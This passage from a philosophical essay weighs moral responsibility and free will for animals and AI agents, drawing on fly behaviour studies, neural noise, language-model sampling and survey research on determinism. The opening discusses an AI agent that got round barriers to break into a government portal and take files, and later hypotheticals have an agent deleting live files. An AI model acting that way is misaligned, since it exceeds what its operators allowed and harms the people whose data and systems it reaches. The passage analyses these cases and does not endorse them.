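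Matthias's argument applies best to the break-in itself, since perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that this agent would enter this portal during this task. But people can be responsible for harm without foreseeing its details. A handler who lets a half-trained dog roam the yard can be responsible for a bite without knowing which visitor the dog would bite, or when. If the company knew that its agents sometimes got round barriers to finish a task, it could have foreseen this kind of incident and limited what the agent could reach. How much blame it could deserve for the break-in therefore depends on what its staff knew in June and what precautions they took.

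The argument hardly applies to the delay. Deciding when to tell a government about a breach is an ordinary human decision, and a learning machine does not make it unpredictable. If the delay was wrong, there is no gap in responsibility for it.

A sceptic would add that the gap in *desert* is not new, because nobody deserved blame before learning machines existed. Gogoshin reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the sceptics' view of free will. She accepts that AI systems can't be responsible in the traditional sense and that this creates gaps, but argues that the gaps aren't unique to AI and don't threaten what people should care about most, including preventing and repairing harm. OpenAI can close off the route its agent used, tell the Australian government what the agent took, and change how quickly it reports such incidents, whether or not anyone deserves to suffer.

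John Danaher worries that this won't satisfy the public. When something terrible happens, people want the law to punish somebody, and they may lose trust in it if there is nobody to punish. Peter Königs replies that penalties with purely forward-looking aims can meet that demand. For example, a large fine for late disclosure might satisfy angry citizens and give every company a reason to report sooner.

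Gogoshin describes another proposal, in which a sufficiently senior officer could agree in advance to answer for everything a military robot does, even if nothing else connected the officer with a particular failure. That would give victims someone to approach, and give the officer a strong reason to insist on safeguards. But if the officer had taken every reasonable care and the robot still failed, he would not deserve blame just because he had agreed to take it.

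### If the output was a random draw

A language model typically gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose engineers reran the OpenAI agent's research task a hundred times from the same starting point, and the agent broke into the portal in four runs. Could OpenAI say that the breach was just bad luck?

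It would be bad luck that the breach happened on that occasion. But a company that ran a thousand such tasks should expect about forty break-ins, and it could learn this by testing. Randomness makes a particular run harder to predict, but it's no harder to see that the system is unsafe. If the company had tested the agent thoroughly and found no break-ins in a million runs, it would have a much better excuse because of the care it had taken.

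The draw wouldn't make the agent responsible either, for the reason Galen Strawson gave about people. If the draw were the causal source of the break-in, the break-in would pass Gudmunsen's test, because randomness isn't an agent and so no *other agent* would be the source. But Gudmunsen points out that when designers write the list from which a machine's desires are drawn, their choices may still be the strongest influence on what it does. Engineers who train a model shape the probabilities in much the same way. Even if the break-in did pass the test, the agent would still have to understand moral reasons and respond to them, and choosing at random doesn't help it do that.

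Suppose two companies run the same agent with the same safeguards but, by chance, only one has a run that leads to a break-in. That company has to account for stolen files and apologise to a government. People would probably also blame it more, although both companies made the same decisions. Sceptics see such reactions as a sign that blame often depends on things outside anyone's control. A regulator trying to prevent the next breach would have equal reason to inspect both companies.

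## How random animals and machines are

Libertarians about free will think that some of a moral agent's choices must stay open until the agent makes them. Biologists have found order in animal behaviour that looks random, and engineers have found that a language model can answer the same question in different ways even when its settings are meant to remove randomness. So we can't assume that animals have this openness and computers lack it just because animals are erratic and computers follow instructions.

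### Flies in a white drum

A fruit fly in free flight travels fairly straight and then turns sharply, by up to 90 degrees in a twentieth of a second. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) studied what produces these turns when nothing around the fly changes. They glued each fly to a hook attached to a meter that measured how hard the fly was trying to turn. The fly then flew in place for half an hour inside a lit drum.

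The experiment used three groups of 13 flies. One group saw only blank white walls, which stayed still whatever the flies did. Flies in the other two groups could rotate the drum by trying to turn, and saw either a single black stripe or an even pattern. The flies with blank walls kept turning, although they had nothing to respond to.

The researchers use "robot-hypothesis" for the view that a brain converts input into output and any variation left over is noise. The simplest kind of noise would make a turn equally likely at every moment, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. The researchers had a computer generate 13 series of such turns and compared the intervals between them with those from three groups of flies. All three groups of flies departed further from ideal randomness than the computer series did, and differences as large as those among the four groups would arise by chance less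 than once in a thousand times. The flies also had more long pauses than this kind of noise would produce.

More complicated noise can also produce long pauses, if the chance of a turn itself drifts at random. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the order of each fly's intervals between turns. If earlier intervals had no influence on later ones, shuffling should make little difference to the pattern. The shuffled series seldom reproduced the pattern in the flies' records, so the timing of a fly's next turn seems to depend partly on its earlier turns.

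The researchers then used part of each record to forecast the rest. Their forecasts improved when they used nonlinear models, in which a small change can have a disproportionately large effect. They concluded that the fly's brain is unstable in a way that magnifies tiny differences. They based this partly on a simple computer model that showed the same sign of nonlinearity only when they made it unstable. But at those settings the model's output no longer resembled a fly's, so this inference is less secure than the shuffling test.

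"Not simply random" therefore means that noise alone doesn't explain the pattern, not that noise plays no part or that the turns are free. Maye and colleagues call the behaviour indeterministic, meaning that nobody could predict the turns exactly from the fly's surroundings, but they also say that the processes behind it may well be deterministic. This unpredictability is evidence against the robot hypothesis, but not against determinism, which concerns the fly's whole past and everything inside it.

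Later work also found order in fly behavior. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* (2023) applied different measures to the same flies and again found little randomness when there were no stimuli. *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster* (2026) tested flying flies on two consecutive days under three visual conditions and found that some differences between individuals persisted. So some of the variation in a group of flies that looks random comes from lasting differences between individuals.

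### Why an animal should be hard to predict

Björn Brembs, one of the researchers in the fly experiment, thinks evolution has favoured this kind of variability. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) describes a snake that hunts fish by exploiting a reflex. A fish that senses a sudden change in pressure on one side bends into a C and darts the other way. The snake disturbs the water with the back of its body, and the fish darts into its mouth. Cockroaches are harder to exploit because they run from a puff of air at an angle that varies from one escape to the next.

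Animals can also adjust how much their behavior varies. When experimenters heated a tethered fly each time it started to turn left, it learned to make fewer left turns. Sea snails that normally feed with variable movements can learn to make regular ones. Brembs concludes that brains control this variability. A guard dog might benefit from varying its attacks, since an intruder could more easily dodge a dog that always attacked from the left.

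Brembs wants to call this capacity free will, and to ask how much of it an animal has instead of whether it has any. He favours a two-stage model in which the brain generates options somewhat unpredictably, then selects among them according to the animal's desires and character. He accepts that moral responsibility requires more than randomness, because nobody blames a person for harm caused by random convulsions in a seizure.

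His account explains why a dog might vary its behaviour, but he goes too far when he says that brains can choose differently "even in the face of identical circumstances and history". No experiment has given an animal the same history twice. He cites experiments in which researchers removed the nervous systems of leeches and stimulated them with identical electrical pulses. The nervous systems sometimes produced the motor pattern for swimming and sometimes the one for crawling. Removing the body rules out signals from the rest of the leech, but the nervous system itself may be in a different state each time the pulse arrives.

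### Noise in nerve cells

Nerve cells contain many small disturbances that an unstable brain can magnify. Their membranes have pores, called ion channels, that let electrically charged atoms through. According to *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* (2014), heat makes the cell's molecules jostle, which drives a channel to switch between open and closed states in less than a millionth of a second. Synapses, where one cell passes a signal to another, are noisy too. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019) explains that so few molecules carry each signal that their chance movements don't average out. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* (2017) treats synapses as the largest source of noise and ion channels as the next largest.

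Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in nerve cells is noise. *Neural Code* (2017) describes one group who think most of it is, and another who suspect that some of it reflects attention or intentions that experimenters haven't measured. The second group can point out that a cell responds quite consistently to a fluctuating current injected directly into it. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* still attributes much of the variation to noise that carries no signal.

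Such noise could affect what an animal does. *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (Rolls, 2012) shows that in model networks of neurons, random firing just before a choice can influence the outcome. When the guard dog hesitated between holding the visitor at the gate and biting him, noise in its synapses may have made the difference.

But the jostling of molecules could be as deterministic as the motion of billiard balls. Scientists treat it as random because they can't track every molecule. The philosopher Mark Balaguer asked neuroscientists whether randomness in neurons comes from quantum events or only from ordinary heat. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes two of their answers in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Christof Koch said nobody knew yet, and Sebastian Seung thought it was more a question for physicists.

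### Why watching cannot settle it

Erratic behaviour isn't evidence that more than one future is possible, because a fixed rule can produce it. Imagine a toy fly that stores a number between 0 and 1. Before each turn, it replaces its number, x, with 4x(1 − x). It turns left if the new number is below 0.5 and right otherwise, so the starting number determines every turn. If one toy fly starts at 0.200 and another at 0.201, they turn the same way eight times, but on the ninth turn the first goes right and the second goes left.

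| Turn | Fly starting at 0.200 | Fly starting at 0.201 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640, right | 0.642, right |
| 5 | 0.585, right | 0.546, right |
| 8 | 0.402, left | 0.129, left |
| 9 | 0.962, right | 0.449, left |

The flies make the same first eight turns, then turn opposite ways on the ninth. An experimenter who could measure the starting number only to two decimal places would record 0.20 for both flies and might conclude that the ninth turn was random. She could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a fly's undetermined turns were determined, because she could never rule out a number that she had failed to measure.

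*Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* (2013) describes robots that behave in varied ways even though their controllers are purely deterministic. The source of the variation looks "indecipherable" to someone watching from outside. The paper suggests that animals might produce varied behaviour in a similar way.

The best evidence for indeterminism comes from experiments on pairs of entangled particles. Measurements on the two particles agree more often than they could if the results were fixed in advance, unless one particle can influence the other faster than light or the choice of measurements is correlated with the particles' initial states. Aaronson regards physical indeterminism as about as well established as evolution. David Bohm's deterministic theory remains possible because it allows faster-than-light influences. Aaronson replies that its determinism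 never helps anyone predict anything. That is a good reason for physicists to ignore its determinism, but it could still be true. Even if particles do behave indeterministically, someone would still have to show that this affects which way a fly turns or whether a dog bites.

### How a language model draws a word

Engineers can say much more precisely where the variation in a language model comes from. The model scores every piece of text that could come next, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the software agent has begun a sentence about a suspicious folder with "I will", and only three words could follow: "ask" with a score of 2, "delete" with 1 and "wait" with 0.

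To get the probabilities, the software raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "ask" is 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. Engineers can adjust the spread of the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature before it calculates the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4, 2 and 0, which widens the gap between the probability of "ask" and the other two.

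| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| delete | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| wait | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number up to 0.67 selects "ask", one between 0.67 and 0.91 selects "delete", and anything higher selects "wait". A draw of 0.80 therefore selects "delete", but at temperature 0.5 the same draw selects "ask". The software adds the chosen word to the text and the model uses the new text to score the options for the next word, so one draw can change everything that follows.

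The number usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that starts from a number called a seed and repeatedly applies a fixed rule. The rule might be to multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. A seed of 7 then gives 6, 1, 8 and 11, and dividing each by 16 gives draws between 0 and 1. Real generators use much larger numbers, and their output can pass demanding tests of randomness, but the same seed always produces the same draws.

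Other generators measure physical events. Brembs mentions some that use radioactive decay to make unbreakable codes. Many computers combine the two methods by taking a seed from physical noise and using a program to generate numbers from it. So a deterministic program's output may depend on an event that was undetermined until the computer recorded it.

### The same question a thousand times

At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and always takes the word with the highest score. The same request can still produce different answers, although in principle it shouldn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 report, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked Qwen3, a large Chinese model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

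All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 pieces of text, which included the physicist's date of birth. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause was rounding. Computers store such numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to a hundred billion billion and then subtracts a hundred billion billion, the 0.1 is lost and the result is 0. If it subtracts first, the result is 0.1. A company's server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two words have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference in rounding may change which one the model outputs.

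So a customer's answer could depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. When the engineers rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new method was slower, and even an improved version took 42 seconds on a test that had previously taken 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) examined how outputs also vary with hardware, software and numerical precision.

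Thinking Machines notes that the server was deterministic, in the sense that exactly the same set of requests would have produced exactly the same answers. It looked random to a customer because she could see only her own request. The experimenter with the toy flies also saw only part of what determined the behavior, and the same may be true of a handler who can't see why his dog obeys on Monday and not on Tuesday. As with List's levels of description, whether a system counts as random depends on what the description includes.

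Server load can change how an AI model's calculations are rounded, which can change what the model does. If an agent deleted files only when the server was busy because of this, its customers would have no reason to think it freer than an agent that deleted them at any hour, though they could reasonably ask the firm to fix the rounding.

### Swapping the source of chance

Suppose a firm runs two copies of the software agent on the same task. One picks its words using a pseudorandom generator whose seed the firm chose last week, and the other uses a generator that counts radioactive decays. Assume the decays are undetermined and everything else about the two systems is deterministic. Both copies have the same instructions, goals, reasons and probabilities, including a 2 per cent chance of deleting the live files, and both happen to delete them.

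Most of the positions imply that the two deletions are morally alike. Followers of P. F. Strawson would find that both showed the same attitude towards the customer. Floridi and Sanders would record the same harm, and Rowlands would look for the same motives. List would say that both agents had the same options at the level of agency, and Fischer and Ravizza would say that both responded to reasons in the same way. A free-will sceptic would say that neither agent deserves blame, because chance doesn't give an agent the control needed to deserve it.

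Only libertarians have to say that the new generator makes a relevant difference. The past and the laws of nature left the first agent just one possible course of action but left the second at least two, so libertarians think the second agent met a condition for free will that the first did not. They don't have to say that the second agent was free, because Kane and the agent-causal libertarians require more for free will than having more than one possible course of action.

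They also have to say when the future must be open. If the first agent had taken its seed from an undetermined event one second before starting work, its future would have been open until then. It would be strange if an agent could become eligible for blame because its supplier moved a random event from just before the task to the middle of it.

Aaronson imagines an intelligent robot that gets its random numbers from decaying atoms. He thinks it obviously would not "suddenly be robbed of its free will" if someone replaced those numbers with pseudorandom ones.

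Suppose a surgeon made the same change in the guard dog, replacing all the noise in its synapses with pseudorandom noise that had the same statistics. The dog would hesitate, play and guard the gate just as before. If that noise had been the only undetermined thing about the dog, Steward would have to say that the dog no longer acted at all, which is hard to believe. She could reply that a dog's power to settle what it does isn't a kind of noise, so replacing the noise wouldn't remove it. But then the discovery of noise in neurons wouldn't support her view.

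A libertarian may object that a difference can matter even if nobody can detect it, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. This is fair, and the consequence argument gives libertarians a reason to care which generator the agent used. The test therefore doesn't refute them, but it does show that little of what people ordinarily care about would depend on the difference. The customer would have to inspect the agent's wiring to learn whether she was entitled to blame it, because she couldn't tell from its behavior.

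The choice of generator does make one practical difference. Anyone who knew the seed could predict every draw, and anyone who controlled the draws could steer the agent. *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a 2024 talk by Aaronson, describes a harmless version of this that he devised while working at OpenAI. A secret pseudorandom function steers a model's draws so that the text looks normal to readers, but anyone with the key can tell that a machine produced it. An intruder could use a similar trick to make a deletion certain. We would then blame the intruder for interfering with the agent, not for making it deterministic.

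### Running it again

Engineers can replay and copy a program because it can be saved as a file. If a software agent deletes files, they can restore it to its state just before the deletion, and with the same seed and the same rounding it will delete the files every time. If they rerun it, changing only the seed, they can find out whether the agent tends to delete the files or the deletion was a rare slip.

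Engineers could even repeat a run that used random numbers from radioactive decay, provided they had recorded the numbers and could feed them back in. So reproducing a decision doesn't show that it was determined when the agent first made it. These replays are also more limited than the ones van Inwagen imagined, in which God winds back the whole universe.

Nobody can return an animal to exactly the state it was in before and see whether it acts the same way again. The biologist Seymour Benzer did something slightly similar in the 1960s. He put flies at one end of a tube and a light at the other, and separated the flies that ran to the light from those that didn't. When he tested the two groups again, the same percentage ran in each. This suggests that each fly had some probability of running, and that he hadn't simply sorted the keen flies from the reluctant ones. But the second test wasn't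 an exact repeat, because the flies had already been through the first.

An agent may still be responsible for a decision that would come out the same way every time it was replayed. Suppose an animal handler left a gate unlatched because he wanted to catch his bus, and would do the same each time the evening was replayed. A libertarian about free will would see this as evidence that he had no alternative. Others would see it as evidence that he cared more about the bus than about strangers, which is why they were angry with him.

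### What cannot be copied

Copying an agent produces a second one, and Aaronson thinks this may matter more than determinism. He distinguishes free will, which he doesn't think science can fully capture, from what he calls freedom, a strong kind of unpredictability. He grants that ordinary quantum randomness, such as in the timing of a radioactive atom's decay, isn't enough for freedom, because physicists can calculate its probabilities exactly.

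He is interested in uncertainty that nobody can reliably put a probability on, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Almost everyone would agree on the chance that the last digit of a stock market index will be even in three weeks' time, but people don't agree on the chance that humans will meet an alien civilisation within 500 years.

Aaronson suggests that brains might contain uncertainty of this second kind. According to a theorem of quantum mechanics, no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state generally destroys it. Some particles may have been travelling in unknown states since shortly after the Big Bang. If some of them entered a dog's skull and affected its ion channels, and the dog's brain magnified the effects, they could change what the dog decides. In that case, no machine could calculate even the probabilities of what the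 dog would do without making measurements that damaged its brain, and no one could make a perfect copy of the dog. By contrast, anyone with access to an ordinary computer program can read and copy it.

Aaronson is himself sceptical about this, and he lists discoveries that would count against it. For example, the effects of a single particle might take too long to reach a decision, or might leave traces elsewhere from which a predictor could learn about the particle without touching the brain. The particles might also all come from sources that a predictor could measure, such as the sun. Radiation left over from the early universe is a possible exception, but Aaronson notes that if freedom depended on it, people might lose their freedom whenever they went down a deep mine.

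Even if Aaronson's physics is right, being unpredictable probably doesn't make anyone more responsible. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on his *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, found it odd to connect what is special about humans with being impossible to copy or predict. A woman who returns a lost wallet because she knows whose it is doesn't become less honest if a machine predicted that she would. If an ancient particle tips the guard dog towards biting, the fact that nobody can work out the odds doesn't give the dog any more control over the particle.

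Aaronson expects the objection that a limit on what others can know about someone has nothing to do with whether she is free. He replies that he is deliberately replacing a question nobody can settle with one scientists can investigate, as Turing did when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether they can pass for human. That is reasonable in science, but a court deciding whether someone deserves to suffer can't answer an easier question instead.

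His view works better as an account of what would be lost if someone destroyed an agent. He opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge and ideas, and thinks it is worse when they are more valuable or harder to replace. Deleting the last copy of a simulated human brain would then be like murder, but deleting one of several copies would be at worst like damaging property. In the talk, he also remarks that AI is "rewindable and repeatable", so anyone who dislikes one of its poems can ask for another. A person can't go back and choose again, and her choices commit her in a way that a program's don't.

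One of Aaronson's readers, Ben Standeven, objected that bacteria and quantum computers would then have as much inherent value as humans, since nobody can copy them perfectly either. Aaronson replied that he values intelligence and uncopyability when they are so mixed that no one can separate them. An ordinary AI with a quantum source of random numbers wouldn't qualify, because it would behave just as intelligently if someone unplugged the source. A machine that ran on noisy analogue hardware might qualify, so his view doesn't favour animals over machines as such. It also doesn't distinguish the guard dog from its handler, since the dog would be just as hard to copy.

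Copying makes little difference to blame for what has already happened. If someone duplicated the handler the night after he left the gate unlatched, he would still be the one who left it that way, and his double would wrongly remember doing it. A backup also doesn't settle how to treat a being that can suffer. If someone beat the guard dog in the afternoon and then restored it from a perfect copy made that morning, the dog would still have been in pain.

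## What people judge when determinism is put to them

P. F. Strawson denied that people would need to give up resentment if determinism were true. Philosophers can debate whether he was right, but it is partly a question of fact whether people would give it up. Researchers have tried to answer that question by describing a deterministic world to people and asking whom they would blame. This method cannot show who is right about free will, because most people might agree that a thief in such a world deserves blame and be mistaken, as people often are about probability.

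The results can still support or weaken particular arguments. Galen Strawson objected that attitudes such as resentment already involve the intuition that determinism rules out moral responsibility: "The reactive attitudes enshrine the incompatibilist intuition." If he is right, people should blame a thief less once they learn that the past determined the theft. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues point out in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006) that this objection fails if most people's attitudes are not sensitive to determinism.

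### The computer that predicts a robbery

Nahmias and colleagues avoided the word "determinism" because in earlier surveys most people either didn't know it or took it to mean the opposite of free will. They asked students to imagine a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. In 2150, twenty years before a man called Jeremy Hall is born, the computer deduces that he will rob a bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195, and he does. In one group, 76% of the students said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. In another, 83% said that he was morally blameworthy.

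*Surveying Freedom* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2005) gives the numbers behind these percentages and the results for versions in which Jeremy does something good or ordinary. The participants were undergraduates who had not studied the free will problem, and each answered one question about one version.

| What Jeremy does | Acts of his own free will | Deserves blame or praise | Could have chosen not to |
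|---|---|---|---|
| Robs a bank | 16 of 21 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 21 |
| Saves a child | 15 of 22 | 16 of 18 | 8 of 21 |
| Goes jogging | 15 of 19 | Not asked | 6 of 14 |

These groups are small. If three of the sixteen students who thought the robbery was free had disagreed, the figure would have fallen from 76% to 62%. But two other stories gave similar results. In one, a universe starts over and over from the same conditions, and every time a woman decides to steal a necklace. Here 66% said she acted of her own free will, and 77% said it would be fair to blame her. In the other, genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's values. A man whose adoptive family was selfish keeps a wallet he finds, while his identical twin, whose adoptive family was kind, returns one. In one group, 76% thought both men acted of their own free will, but only 60% of another group blamed the man who kept the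 wallet.

Students considered a scenario in which determinism is true and a man named Jeremy saves a child. Most of those asked whether he could have chosen not to save the child said no, yet nearly everyone in another group praised him for it. Because different students answered the two questions, we don't know how many people would hold both opinions. Dennett held a similar pair of views about Martin Luther, who he thought could be responsible for his stand against the Church even if he could not have done otherwise.

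The supercomputer story stresses prediction more than determinism. Nahmias and colleagues wondered whether some students found the computer no more threatening than a God who knows the future. But when they tried a version in which it was physically impossible for Jeremy to do anything else, the answers followed the same trend.

### Anger and the abstract question

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) made the inevitability more obvious. They told students at the University of Utah about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens. If John decides to have French fries for lunch in Universe A, then given the past, he *had* to decide that. Universe B is similar, except that earlier events don't completely cause human decisions. Over 90% of the students thought our universe was more like Universe B.

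One group then considered whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of this group, 72% said he was fully morally responsible. The figure was 50% for a much shorter story in which Bill stabs his family.

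If nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, Bill can't be either. Nichols and Knobe suspected that people's feelings about the murders explained the conflict, so they compared two crimes in equally concrete stories. Most people said that a man in Universe A who cheats on his taxes could not be fully responsible, but a clear majority said that a rapist there could be. In Universe B, most people thought both men could be. They also cite an experiment in which people who had watched a film of a bully beating up a teenager judged careless characters in unrelated stories more harshly than people who had watched abstract shapes did.

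Nichols and Knobe lean towards the view that emotion distorts these judgements and that people's underlying theory is incompatibilist, but they accept that more research could change this view. Emotion may instead be part of how people normally recognise responsibility, since people with certain emotional deficits sometimes give bizarre answers to moral questions.

Anger can't explain all of the earlier results, because jogging makes few people angry. Nichols and Knobe give less weight to the answers about free will, which they regard as a philosophers' term, than to those about responsibility. But students also praised Jeremy for saving the child, and if emotion produced that answer, it must have been closer to admiration than anger. The word "fully" in the abstract question may also matter, because someone who thinks that determinism reduces responsibility without removing it would have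 to answer no.

When Nichols and Knobe explained the conflict to 19 people and made them choose, 10 kept the general principle and 9 kept their judgement of Bill. A similar conflict could arise over machines. The customer who has just lost her files is in much the same position as someone reading about Bill, while a committee writing general rules for software agents is considering something closer to the abstract question. The customer and the committee might disagree even if they had the same opinions about determinism.

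### Twenty countries

Most participants in the early studies were American students, but Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, surveyed 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. Nearly half read about a universe like Universe A, in which Bill kills his family with a bomb. The rest read about Martin, who decides to kill a friend. Scientists have secretly put a chip in his brain that would make him commit the murder if he decided against it, but they never need to use it. Like the builder's apprentice with the hidden device, Martin has no alternative, but nobody interferes with him.

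| Judgement | Bill, whose act the past determined | Martin, who had no alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Acted freely | 47% | 82% |
| Control, from 1 to 7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Punishment, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Fewer than half thought that Bill acted freely, yet the average blame rating was above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Some people must have blamed him while denying that he acted freely. If everyone who thought he acted freely had given him the maximum of 7, and everyone else the minimum of 1, the average would have been only 3.8.

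The difference between the columns may not be the effect of determinism, because the stories also differ in other ways. Bill murders his children, for instance, while Martin murders his wife's lover. Nobody in the survey read about Bill making the same decision in a universe where it wasn't determined.

The difference also varied by region. People in Europe, the Americas and the Middle East generally blamed Bill less than Martin, but people in mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia assigned the two men similar blame and punishment. Hannikainen and colleagues connect this with evidence that people in East Asia pay more attention to the situation when explaining someone's behavior. A philosopher who appeals to what "we" think about the origins of an action may therefore be describing a view that is common only in some regions.

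### Are people answering the question?

Nearly a third of those who read about Bill failed a comprehension check by saying that his decision had not come about through earlier events, although in the story everything did. Hannikainen and colleagues left them out of the main results. Researchers call this error intrusion, because people bring indeterminism into a world that has none. It can make them look like compatibilists when they are judging an undetermined choice.

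The opposite error, called bypassing, confuses determinism with something closer to fate. Someone who makes this error thinks that if earlier events determined that the handler would leave the gate unlatched, he would have done so *whatever* he wanted. Anybody who believed that would have a good reason not to blame him. *Freedom and Chance* (Carstensen, 2021) describes research by Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray that found a strong correlation between this error and denying free will. Many apparent incompatibilists may therefore be objecting to something that determinism doesn't imply.

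Other evidence counts against this explanation. According to *Freedom From What?* (2022), participants who thought determinism rules out freedom generally did not deny that desires and decisions cause actions. Carstensen tried to prevent the error by saying in the stories that people's mental states cause their actions, and checked for both errors afterwards. The 158 online participants read about universes with and without determinism, including one that explicitly involved chance.

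Carstensen expected people to deny free will in both the universe of chance and the deterministic one, but those who understood the stories denied it only in the deterministic one. Carstensen and three colleagues put the same conclusion in the title of a 2023 paper, *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*, which List cites for the idea that people ordinarily think of a free choice as a fork in the road. If this is right, ordinary people don't start out sharing philosophers' worry that an undetermined choice is just luck. But many of Carstensen's participants struggled to understand what chance would mean here, so they may not have noticed the problem.

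Excluding everyone who misunderstands determinism may also leave a sample that doesn't think like the rest of the public. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, argues that researchers should stop treating bypassing as a mistake that experiments should be designed to prevent. People say that in a deterministic universe a person's actions would not depend on her beliefs and values, but a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. Other experiments suggest that people don't judge volcanoes to be bypassed either. People also think that someone in such a universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist one. Knobe concludes that people have an extreme view of human agency and think determinism would wreck it but leave computers working normally.

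In a reply to Knobe, Sam Murray describes experiments in which a fair number of participants contradicted themselves. They agreed both that a person would do something "no matter what" and that there was at least a slight chance he would choose otherwise, even if everything beforehand had been the same. Murray suspects that people who haven't studied philosophy have no concept of determinism at all. Knobe thinks they have two conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, but don't spend decades trying to reconcile them. The published results are consistent with either view. *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* cites nine papers as evidence that most people are natural incompatibilists and seven as evidence that they are natural compatibilists.

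This dispute limits how much the surveys can support either Strawson. If Murray is right, the participants weren't responding to determinism, so their answers can't show whether it affects blame. If Knobe is right, many people would excuse a thief whose actions were determined because they think his beliefs and values would no longer affect what he did. P. F. Strawson could reply that determinism doesn't have that consequence.

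### Belief, desire and manipulation

Some researchers have tried to weaken people's belief in free will instead of asking them to imagine another universe. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) describe studies in which this made people more permissive and more in favour of lighter punishments. But a project that repeated 100 prominent psychology experiments could not reproduce an influential finding that weakening the belief affects behaviour, and other researchers have had similar difficulties. Nichols and Knobe mention research from the 1980s in which students classed as determinists were no less punitive than other students, but suspect that the questionnaire misclassified some people. So far there is little firm evidence that people who change their minds about determinism then treat wrongdoers differently.

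People respond more clearly to what an agent wanted. In an experiment that Nichols and Knobe describe, kidnappers give a man a drug that makes it impossible for him to disobey, and order him to do something immoral. Participants held him more responsible if he had wanted to do it all along. This fits Strawson's idea that blame depends on the quality of someone's will. But quality of will isn't the whole explanation, because even the willing man got fairly low responsibility ratings.

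Manipulation seems to affect people's judgements of responsibility more than determinism does. In pilot studies, Nahmias and colleagues described a man whose brain someone had manipulated to make him deliberate and act in a certain way, and almost everyone said he was neither free nor responsible. That agrees with what Pereboom expects readers to say about Professor Plum when the neuroscientists intervene. But most people did not say the same about Jeremy, Jill or the twins, so they don't seem to accept Pereboom's further claim that ordinary determinism is no different. People might therefore excuse a program because engineers shaped its aims, and it would be easy to mistake this for a judgement about determinism.

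### Robots and programs

Early research on machines focused on consciousness. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2015 study by Joshua Shepherd in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious. Later work by Eddy Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall suggests that emotions such as guilt, pride and regret are an important part of the link between consciousness and free will. People may be more likely to see a robot as free if it feels bad about what it has done than if it merely registers its surroundings.

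These findings suggest that people deny free will to machines more because they think machines lack feelings than because they think machines are determined. Determinism may still matter, though, because people may assume that a machine without feelings must follow a fixed program. A participant who reads that a robot feels regret might also imagine that its choices aren't fixed.

List says that research on public beliefs, including a 2024 paper by Aníbal Astobiza, suggests that people generally don't think AI systems have free will. Since that research was done, software agents that carry out long tasks have become much more familiar, and people who have given one access to their files may answer differently from people who have only imagined doing so. Their opinions could have moved either way, because using an agent also gives people more chances to see it fail in ways no person would.

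Experiments cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* found that people sometimes blame AI systems. If the same people deny that those systems have free will, they are judging them as some of Hannikainen's participants judged Bill. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people whether they blame a system and whether they think it has free will. They would also have to ask what participants mean by blame, since only some of them may think that the system deserves anything.

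### An experiment that would separate the possibilities

No researcher seems to have described the same animal or machine as deterministic to one group and undetermined to another, then asked both groups whether it deserved blame. Knobe's comparison comes close, but it concerned whether a computer's output would depend on its code, not whether the computer could do wrong. The research by Shaun Nichols that Steward uses shows how people think agents and inanimate objects ordinarily work, but not what they would conclude about blame if told otherwise.

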